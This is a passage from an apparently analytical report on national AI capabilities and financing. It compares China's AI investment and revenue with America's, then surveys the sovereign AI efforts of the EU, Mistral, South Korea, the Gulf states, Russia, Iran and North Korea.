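More importantly, the count also omits what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build data centres without needing to sell shares to investors. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group, an American firm that sells research on China's economy, forecasts that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. That compares with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. Large American companies also spend their own profits, but including such spending for both countries still narrows the gap.

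| Measure | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 times |
| Spending on data centres and other AI infrastructure, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 times |
| Yearly AI revenue of leading developers, at the rate of August–September 2026 | $105 billion | About $11 billion | 10 times |

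The infrastructure figures are the best guide to how much each country is investing in AI now, because they include most of the money spent on chips. Even so, they make China look slightly stronger than it is, because its companies pay more for restricted chips.

Investment in China has also risen sharply since 2025. *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives further figures from the Rhodium report. Investors had bought 282 billion yuan (about $42 billion) of shares in Chinese AI firms by 21 August. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion in all of 2025.

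State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. The state's share was much larger in chips and servers, where state-linked investors supplied 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%.

Companies in both countries are running short of spare cash. The combined free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. That of five large American companies fell from $191 billion to $14 billion, but they raised $163 billion in debt in those six months. Chinese companies depend more on selling shares and on bank loans. Alibaba's profit fell 75% in the second quarter while its investment rose 75%, and it then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening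 gap in private capital investment*.

### What Chinese AI companies earn

Revenue could eventually replace investors' money, but Chinese developers earn little so far. In late summer 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion. Epoch AI's figures for the six leading Chinese firms add up to about $11 billion: $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Rhodium's total for seven firms is similar, at $10.7 billion.

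The real gap is somewhat smaller because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover selling access to models and exclude the revenue AI brings in through advertising, shopping and cloud services. But those businesses depend heavily on Chinese consumers, whose spending has slowed.

Low prices explain much of the difference. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in 2025, a similar share to ChatGPT's. But a standard MiniMax video subscription could cost as little as 55 yuan, about $8 a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax's apps had a gross margin of 4.7%.

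Open weights also make it hard for a developer to charge more. On 26 August Zhipu offered a new model, GLM 5.3 Flash, on OpenRouter at half price and published its weights. A day later 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of estimated customer spending on its models.

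AI Plus encourages companies to publish their models in this way. The policy helps AI spread, because competing suppliers push prices down, but it leaves developers less money to train the next model. Moonshot is trying to recover some of the lost income. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from the model.

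With so little revenue, these companies depend on investors' optimism. In August investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its yearly revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. That optimism can fade quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

### Whether public money has bought frontier models

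DeepSeek, China's best-known AI success, began with private money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer, which was using AI in almost all its trading strategies by the end of 2017. The fund's AI work led to DeepSeek in 2023, according to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*, and the fund's profits paid for the research behind R1.

The state became an important investor in DeepSeek only after the company had succeeded. In October 2026 DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the biggest investors, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. In the study of guidance funds, by contrast, the state mostly invested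 before private funds did.

Even that sum may be too small. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, and DeepSeek's founder said in November that the company could not afford to train the largest models (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Chan also told the US House committee that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips. A small team with private money could once come close to the frontier, but staying there now costs far more than a hedge fund can pay.

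Zhipu is better evidence for public investment. State-backed funds from Beijing and Hangzhou invested in it before its recent rise, and by September 2026 it ranked among the world's top seven developers. But it had many other investors, and Moonshot and DeepSeek built comparable models with much less early help from the state. Public money probably made Zhipu stronger, but China would probably have had a model of that quality without it.

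China's chip industry could hardly have grown as it has without the state. A chip factory costs billions and may take many years to turn a profit, if it ever does, so private investors have good reason to stay away. Public investment has produced chips that developers can use for serious work. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. According to Fortune, the model matched models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released about five months earlier, in February. This is a clear advance on DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips.

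Public money has given China a chip industry that can support some frontier work but is far too small to replace American chips. China's chipmakers still lack extreme-ultraviolet machines, which no fund can buy for them.

Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep its money focused on chips even if it spends more aggressively, which would leave AI developers dependent on the stock market. If share prices fall, Beijing will have to decide whether to rescue the developers. It has used state capital to build industries before, and ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares the rush of money into AI with earlier ones into solar panels and electric cars. In those industries China could win by making a good product more cheaply than anyone else, but low prices alone will not give it the most capable AI model.

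## Whether any other state can reach the frontier

No state other than the United States or China is likely to build the world's best AI model before 2030, but several can build good ones. The French company Mistral released a model in October 2026 that trails the best American ones by perhaps eight to ten months. South Korea plans to invest $3.5 billion in a frontier model from next year. Many governments want sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centres under their own control, so that no foreign government or company can cut them off.

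### What the other democracies have

| | Main programme and public money | Publicly backed chips | Leading domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to €10 billion for AI gigafactories, of which about €1 billion is firm | JUPITER in Germany, about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Mistral Large 4, 8 to 10.5 months behind American models |
| Britain | £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan | Isambard-AI, 5,448 Nvidia chips | None near the frontier under British ownership |
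| South Korea | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a frontier model | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s for its national contest | Motif 3, probably more than four months behind |
| Japan | More than ¥10 trillion by 2030 for chips and AI together | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 Nvidia H200s | Rakuten's largest model, built on DeepSeek V3 of December 2024 |
| India | About $1.2 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips on a national portal | Sarvam 105B, a tenth the size of Mistral Large 4 |
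| Canada | C$2 billion for public and private compute | Small research clusters | Cohere's Command models, made for businesses |

The best model from outside the United States and China is arguably either Mistral Large 4 or Motif 3, and other countries' models are further behind.

The Indian figure comes from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). A developer cannot use all the chips in that total as one machine, because the portal brings together different types from many providers. Britain has one of the world's best AI laboratories in Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and helps to build Gemini. But Google has owned it since 2014, so an American company decides what happens to its models.

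### The EU's gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a plan for very large data centres called AI gigafactories, and it opened bidding in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and 18 member states that would attract at least €20 billion of private money.

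Little of the public money is certain. The EU's own half comes in two phases, for four medium sites and three larger ones:

first phase = 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

second phase = 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion.

Only the first €1 billion is available now. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have yet to agree on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Member states would provide the other €5 billion by ordering computing time, and each decides how much to buy. LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d'IA : l'UE lance son projet AI Gigafactories* reports that France has promised €100 million by 2027, but only if a French site wins.

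Companies have other doubts. The subsidy pays for chips but not for buildings, networks, staff or electricity. Few European firms want to rent computing power to train their own models, but the rules reserve half of each site for training. Industry experts estimate that training makes up about 30% of current demand.

The Commission had received no bids by 22 October, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence on its own, since bidders had three more weeks and often wait until the end. But the Commission has since moved the deadline for the larger sites twice, most recently to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bidders for the medium sites have until 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay "very regrettable"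 in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) and said that member states had asked for time to arrange finance and contracts. Winners have up to 18 months from signing to start operating, so the first sites may not open until 2028.

They will also be small by American standards. A larger site must begin with up to twice as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. If that factory is JUPITER, the site would start with up to 48,000 chips. If those were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the site would have the equivalent of up to 120,000 H100s, about a tenth of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 has today.

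A French consortium that includes Orange and Capgemini plans a bigger network of data centres, totalling one gigawatt, for €10 billion. That budget seems too low, because Huawei's Horinger site cost about $38 million per megawatt, and at that rate a gigawatt would cost about $38 billion.

### Mistral

Mistral has built a competitive model, Large 4, without a gigafactory. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 9,500 H100s, in its own European data centres.

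Training 49 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Mistral's chips could do that in about 18 days at 40% of their peak speed. Mistral hasn't published the number of tokens, and later training stages add to the total, but the calculation shows why a company with a 10-megawatt cluster can train a mixture-of-experts model.

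Mistral's Large 4 reached its level of performance 8 to 10.5 months after American models did, according to an estimate by the French technology site Frandroid, reported in Head Topics' *Mistral AI : Le retard sur l'IA américaine confirmé*. The estimate is based on when American models first matched Large 4's score on Frandroid's own combined scale, and the range depends on which model counts as having matched it. Mistral's chief executive puts the gap at "a few months". China's Kimi K3 reached the same level in mid-July, about three months before Large 4 came out.

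Mistral is closer to the frontier than its computing power would suggest. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 126 times as many as Mistral's training cluster. If each doubling takes 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, Mistral should be almost two years behind. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic needs many of its chips to serve customers. Like the Chinese developers, Mistral also probably gains a great deal from using methods that others have already shown to work.

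Keeping up will be harder for Mistral, which released one large model in 2026 while American companies raised the record on Frandroid's scale nine times. Frandroid calculates that Mistral's next model, Large 5, must gain 15 to 19 points to come within six months of the leaders in the first half of 2027. Large 4 gained 20 points over its predecessor, but that took 11 months.

Mistral also has to compete with free Chinese models. Artificial Analysis gave a preview of Large 4 a score of 38, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). It also found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on one programming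 test from 28% to 41%, level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, though Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Many customers will probably choose Mistral as much for European control as for performance.

### South Korea's national contest

South Korea tried to produce a national model through a knockout competition. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, gave them chips and set a target of matching about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

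The ministry wanted originality as well as performance. In January 2026 it removed Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because Naver had adapted foreign models instead of training its own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. Japan takes a looser view of what counts as a national model, since it helped fund Rakuten's adaptation of a DeepSeek model.

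In August the ministry eliminated the start-up Motif, although its model had the best benchmark score. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points in the evaluation, and experts and users awarded the other 60. The best and worst teams were only four points apart on benchmarks, so Motif's large lead on the index gave it little advantage. The ministry judged Motif's model less usable, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (The Korea Times, 2026).

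The contest therefore rewarded models that Korean firms could use, which is a sensible goal but different from reaching the frontier. Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's tests in August, 13 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. This suggests a gap of more than four months, though the tests may have changed in between. The ministry called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China, while Downing says Mistral Large 4 is. Mistral Large 4 scored 38, but the two scores can't show which model is better because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September.

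The South Korean government decided it needed a different approach because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a separate frontier project from March 2027, and private companies must match the sum. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the state would take shares in the venture instead of giving grants. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. That is around $290,000 per chip, so the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and running costs. The other 800 billion won is for training data.

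Each Rubin chip has nearly nine times the computing power of an H100, so the project would have about 88,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to train a model on the scale of today's frontier models, but it is only about 7% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and the project also needs some of it for experiments. Nam reports that the project aims to compete with leading Chinese open models. South Korea has a fair chance of coming close to that target, but little chance of overtaking the American leaders.

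The original contest will continue, and two finalists should emerge in February. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the contest still has a purpose, arguing that companies and government agencies will probably use the frontier project's model instead if that project succeeds (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

Korean public spending on AI goes far beyond these two projects. President Lee Jae Myung proposed 21.3 trillion won for AI and chips in 2027, nearly double this year's amount, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. It gives the science ministry 4.6 trillion won for AI chips, data and workforce training, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). That sum probably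 includes most of the money for the frontier project.

### What each choice costs in dependence

A government that cannot lead still has several ways to get capable AI, but none makes it fully independent. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) points out that even a model run inside the country may need foreign chips, software and updates.

Building a frontier model is the most expensive choice, and it leaves a state dependent on American chips. South Korea plans to buy chips from Nvidia, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. Both programmes would stall if the United States refused export licences.

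A smaller national model needs fewer chips and can do well in the local language and in public services, but it is useful only if people choose it. In December three Korean groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will launch free AI agents that run on domestic models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). Although the government promises unlimited use, it is lending the groups computing power equal to 512 B200 chips, roughly one for every 100,000 South Koreans, and plans to add more. Pickle, a private competitor, gained more than 400,000 monthly users within weeks of its launch in October.

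Renting American models gives a country the best AI for the least money up front, but the US government can cut off access. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care now ask above all for a service that nobody can cut off. Stock has a commercial interest in saying so, because Mistral sells an alternative to American models, but the June suspension makes the concern reasonable.

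Chinese open-weight models are cheap, and nobody can take back a copy that a user has downloaded. But users still depend on Chinese companies for new versions, and Stock warns that Beijing could restrict exports of future models. Losing access to new versions would hurt users gradually, because a model that is good today will be well behind within a year. A hidden change to a model could also make it leak a company's secrets, though that risk applies to any model whose training outsiders can't inspect.

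Countries can also pool their money. This makes sense for chips and power, which most cannot afford alone, but the gigafactories show how long it can take 18 governments to agree on who pays.

Tran suggests asking whether a government could change AI suppliers without disrupting essential services. By that test, many countries would do best to rent the strongest models for most work and keep an open-weight model running on their own machines as a backup. This costs far less than a frontier project and protects against a sudden loss of access, but not against falling behind.

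### Power over the chip supply

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have more influence over frontier AI than one would expect from their models. Leading AI chips depend on ASML's Dutch-built machines and TSMC's Taiwanese factories, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three biggest memory makers. Japanese companies supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and many of the machines that apply it.

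A company in any of these countries could hold up production everywhere, because replacing it would take years. Japan used this leverage in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea during a political dispute. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions on China are a larger example, and the American controls on chipmaking would be much weaker without them.

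Using this power against the United States would be far harder. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, which gives Washington legal and practical control over their export. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. A Dutch ban on sales to Taiwan or South Korea would hurt those two countries first, since most of the machines go to them.

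Control of a supply chain also lets a state block others, but it does not give that state a good model of its own. Its main value to these countries is as bargaining power. South Korea, for example, can offer the memory that Nvidia needs, and in 2025 Nvidia agreed on a plan with the Korean government and industry for more than 260,000 AI chips.

### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and energy, but they buy their best chips from the United States on American terms. G42, a state-linked company in Abu Dhabi, leads the Emirati effort. The UAE once tried to work with both China and the United States, but it cut its AI ties with China in 2023 under American pressure, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026).

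G42 and several American companies are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, including one gigawatt for OpenAI's Stargate UAE. Epoch AI made a very rough estimate in 2025, based on power capacity, that the full campus could have the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. American companies will run and use much of the campus, so the UAE will host far more computing power than it controls.

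Confirmed deliveries are much smaller. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, or about 7,000 H100s, to the UAE and had a licence for additional chips equivalent to almost three times that number. That month the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. That would give each company roughly as much computing power as South Korea plans for its frontier project. Humain's first data centre is to have 18,000 of these chips.

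The war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, exposed the weakness of this strategy. DW reports that Iran aimed missiles and drones at offices and data centres used by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the UAE. Iran and then the United States blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which delayed hardware deliveries. The damage is hard to judge because Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of the strikes, according to evidence from the investigative group Bellingcat.

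Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the UAE still has the energy, land, capital and political will to build at scale. That is true, but owners of chips worth billions now have to weigh the country's cheap power against the need for air defence and insurance, a problem they wouldn't have in Texas or Norway.

The Gulf states' spending on AI has not yet produced a leading model. Researchers told DW that results from Jais, an Emirati model for Arabic, were "surprisingly poor", and independent testers found that K2 Think, a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi's AI university, performed worse than its makers had claimed. The UAE pays salaries that compete with Silicon Valley's but relies heavily on foreign experts.

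### Russia

Russia wants to lead in AI but lacks the chips. In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia, and many Russian programmers left the country. Russia has no factory that can make comparable chips, so it relies on smuggling, old stock and whatever China can spare. The best-known Russian models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex, but neither company is among the world's leading developers. Other Russian companies build on Chinese models. The online bank T-Bank, for example, based its T-pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. Because China is also short of chips, Russia is more likely to remain a user of Chinese open-weight models than to become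 a competitor.

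## AI programmes in Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea are much further from the frontier than Russia. Sanctions prevent both from legally buying advanced chips, and neither has a known data centre close in size to the largest American ones. Both still benefit from using AI in hacking, propaganda and policing, where an older or smaller model is often good enough.

### Iran's national plan

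In 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, ordered a national effort in AI. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which keeps education and culture in line with the state's Islamic principles, approved a national AI document in 2024. Its goal is for Iran to rank among the world's top ten countries in AI by 2032, and the government set up a National AI Organisation to coordinate the work. Iran has a far better chance of reaching the top ten in a ranking based on the number of research papers than in one based on models or chips.

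In March 2025 Iranian officials showed a prototype of a national AI platform, designed to run AI services on computers inside the country. It could keep working when foreign companies refuse to serve Iranians or when the government cuts off the internet. American and Israeli attacks damaged the platform in 2026, and Iran plans to rebuild it. Officials also planned a national centre for GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, but it is unclear whether the centre opened.

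Some reports put Iran's AI budget at about $115 million and others at more than $215 million. The figures may cover different programmes or years, or they may be the same sum converted at different exchange rates, since Iran's official and market rates are far apart. Both amounts are small. Huawei's Horinger data centre cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $115 million would buy roughly 1,500 H100-equivalents and $215 million about 2,700. Iran would probably get fewer, because it has to pay smugglers' prices and needs money for staff and research.

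Iran trains good researchers but loses many of them. About 3% of the researchers in MacroPolo's sample from the 2019 NeurIPS conference took their first degree in Iran, but Iran was not among the main countries where people in the sample worked. Sanctions leave those who stay with few chips, and the government makes their work harder by shutting down the internet. A shutdown that began on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, lasted 88 days. Developers rely on the internet for software, research papers and open-weight models, so they are unlikely to keep up during a shutdown that long.

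### What Iran uses AI for

The fullest account of Iran's use of AI in 2026 is Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). Its main conclusion is that AI made Iran faster at things it already did, and that Iran's power still rests on missiles, cheap drones, hackers and its position beside the Strait of Hormuz. This is a fairly modest conclusion from a company that sells information about security threats and so has a reason to make them sound serious.

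AI helped Iran most with propaganda. A group called Explosive Media made a popular series of videos that mocked President Trump with Lego-style characters. It describes itself as independent, but its representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. The group can make a two-minute video in about a day with AI. Iranian diplomats' accounts also posted AI-generated jokes and insults. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, counted nearly a billion views of the accounts' posts in 50 days. These figures are better evidence of the propaganda's reach than of its influence on people's opinions.

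Iranian state media also used AI to exaggerate support at home. In January they broadcast a fake video of a huge crowd around an Iranian flag. Some pro-government rallies really were large, but people dismissed genuine photographs of them as AI-generated. When fake images are common, real ones are easier to deny, which can hurt the government that spread the fakes.

Iranian hackers use chatbots to research targets, write code and compose convincing messages in other languages. Investigators have found traces of chatbot use in several campaigns. The French security firm HarfangLab concluded that in one of them AI had sped up the attackers' work but could not make up for their poor technical understanding.

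There is much less evidence that Iran's weapons use AI. Before the war, Iranian commanders often said that their missiles, drones and boats used AI. Recorded Future compared those statements with what became public during the fighting.

| Iranian claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Several types of missile use AI | None from wreckage or from American, Israeli or Gulf officials, and Iran's own wartime statements did not mention it |
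| The Arash-2 drone navigates with AI and struck Israel's main airport in March 2026 | No independent confirmation of the AI or of the strike |
| The Shahed-161 drone uses AI to find targets | Unclear whether Iran used it in the war |
| Unmanned boats can attack on their own | Iran used explosive boats against shipping, but an operator could have steered them or set their course beforehand |

The weapons may still have had AI despite the missing evidence, since an AI component may not survive an explosion and neither side has to publish what it finds. But Iran had advertised these systems for years, so its silence about them during a war is a reason for doubt.

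There is firmer evidence that an Iranian-designed drone can carry AI. In June 2025 Ukraine shot down an upgraded Shahed launched by Russia, and Ukrainian military intelligence found a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside it. The Orin is a small computer, made for robots and similar machines, that can run an AI model without a connection to a data centre, so the drone could recognise a target and steer towards it even if its satellite navigation was jammed. No public examination of a drone that Iran itself launched between late February and the start of June 2026 found anything similar.

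### Cameras and control in Iran

Face recognition is probably the most important use of AI inside Iran. In March 2026 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories reported, citing leaked company records, that Iranian security bodies had used the Russian system FindFace since August 2019. An Iranian start-up first bought a licence for the software. A company run by a member of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic system, later took over and distributed licences.

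FindFace compares faces from cameras, including some in the Tehran metro, with stored images. It also maps a person's relationships by recording who appears with them. The police can store images of a protester and arrest that person and their friends weeks later, instead of making an arrest on the spot.

Iran's use of FindFace against the protests of January 2026 is less certain. An Iranian security researcher told Forbidden Stories that all the evidence suggested it, and Recorded Future considers it very likely, but the internet shutdown hid much of what happened. Iran's use of surveillance technology to enforce its dress code for women is better documented. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the state had increased its use of face recognition and other digital surveillance to suppress dissent. The mission's chair also described reports that the authorities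 used AI, including mobile apps, to enforce the compulsory headscarf. Chinese companies supplied much of the equipment, often through front companies.

Iran's face-recognition surveillance does not require a frontier model. Face recognition is a narrow task that runs well on ordinary chips, and Iran began using FindFace more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Better language models could help the police search messages and reports, but they would add little to the usefulness of the cameras.

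### North Korea's institutes and researchers

North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s. According to *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), from the Stimson Center's 38 North programme, the state founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 under an agency for the information industry. Rivalry between government bodies held the work back, and in 2021 the institute became part of a new ministry with more authority. Kim Il Sung University set up its own technology centre in 2014, and many universities have started AI courses since 2018. The Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* reported that the ruling party's newspaper announced more AI departments in July 2025.

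North Korea publishes no AI budget. Its researchers have described work on drought forecasts, air pollution, power stations and the arrangement of fuel in a nuclear reactor, as well as military subjects. According to NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else*, Pyongyang regards AI more as a tool of national development than as a consumer technology. The research subjects fit that view, though North Korea also sells smartphones that recognise faces and speech.

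*North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Hyuk Kim, 38 North, 2024) gives a rough idea of the scale of the country's AI research, based on a search of an international journal database for about 800 technical terms. North Korea had 161 papers from 2017 to 2023 and ranked 145th of 160 countries. China had about 860,000. Both counts are probably too high, because the terms included statistical methods that many other fields use, but the database leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, where much of its research appears.

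North Korean authors wrote these 161 papers with colleagues from at least 12 countries. Chinese researchers took part in about 70 of them, and some of the Chinese researchers' universities have links to the Chinese armed forces. The United Nations Security Council banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016, although a few of the papers may have come from projects that began earlier. Hyuk Kim found no sign that the joint work had a direct military purpose, but a co-author can still pass on unpublished practical knowledge, such as how to get a training run to work.

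Some North Korean programmers are skilled. Students from two of the country's universities took the first four places in a contest run by the American company HackerEarth, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Unlike Iran, North Korea doesn't lose many of its experts to foreign companies, because it doesn't let them emigrate. But few of them can freely read foreign research or use foreign software, and the state assigns some of the best to hacking and to earning money abroad.

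### Old chips and rented ones

The best evidence about North Korea's hardware comes from its own scientists, who name their equipment in journal articles. In June 2026 South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a research body linked to the country's intelligence service, published an analysis of their papers from 2023 to 2026. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) lists the chips the institute found: Nvidia's Tesla P100, made for data centres; Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070, made for video games; and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, made for phones. The chips date from about 2016 to 2018. American rules ban their sale to North Korea, so they probably came second-hand or through other countries.

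North Korean scientists used these chips to recognise faces, imitate speech and follow moving objects in video. The institute concluded that North Korea has at least laboratory servers and consumer graphics cards, but not necessarily any large AI system. It sees the phone chip as a sign that researchers have started testing AI on small devices. Published papers may not mention the best hardware in the country, because a military laboratory would have good reason to keep its equipment secret.

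A P100 performs about 20 trillion operations a second, a fiftieth as many as an H100. The table uses that ratio and the cost of Horinger to compare both countries' likely resources with those of companies that train large models. Nobody knows how many P100s North Korea has, so the first row is only an illustration.

| Resource | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Tesla P100 chips | About 20 |
| What Iran's reported AI budget could buy | 1,500 to 2,700 |
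| Mistral's training cluster | About 9,500 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre | About 1.2 million |

North Korea would need nearly 60 million P100s to match Colossus 2, and the electricity to run them. By South Korean estimates, the North generates about 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 2.9 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre, the size that DeepSeek is planning, would use about a third of that.

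Access to chips may be a bigger obstacle for North Korea than money. The American government is trying to seize $1.2 billion linked to a North Korean theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, that sum would pay for about 15,000 H100-equivalents, more than Mistral used to train Large 4. But North Korea cannot order thousands of chips openly, and smuggling that many would be hard to hide. It also has other uses for the money, including nuclear weapons.

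Renting chips would be easier than buying them. 38 North warned in 2024 that North Koreans could use foreign cloud services to get around controls on physical goods, but had no evidence that they had. Eight rented H100s would provide as much computing power as 400 P100s. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $17,000 a month, which a front company could easily pay.

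The new US limit on rented computing is unlikely to cover a small rental by a North Korean customer, since it applies only above the equivalent of 758 H100 chips. Older sanctions already forbid almost all American business with North Korea, but enforcing them on a small rental depends on whether the cloud company finds out who its customer really is.

### A chatbot for science questions

North Korea showed its first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. Kim Il Sung University built it with a company best known for a folding phone, according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. A banner at the stand called it a model of "our style", which in North Korea usually means domestically made.

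38 North's analysts think the developers of North Korea's chatbot most likely adapted a foreign open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, and run it on the country's closed network. No outsider has been able to test the chatbot, so this is an inference from North Korea's lack of computing power. The inference is strong because small open models run on an ordinary computer.

The demonstration on state television gave some idea of how the state controls the chatbot's answers. A separate program, called a classifier, first sorts each question by type. In the example, it labelled the question as factual and passed it to the language model. It could also block a political question before it reached the model. A notice at the bottom of the screen forbids "socio-political" and "uncultured" questions and holds users fully responsible for any malicious use, according to *North Korea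 shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026).

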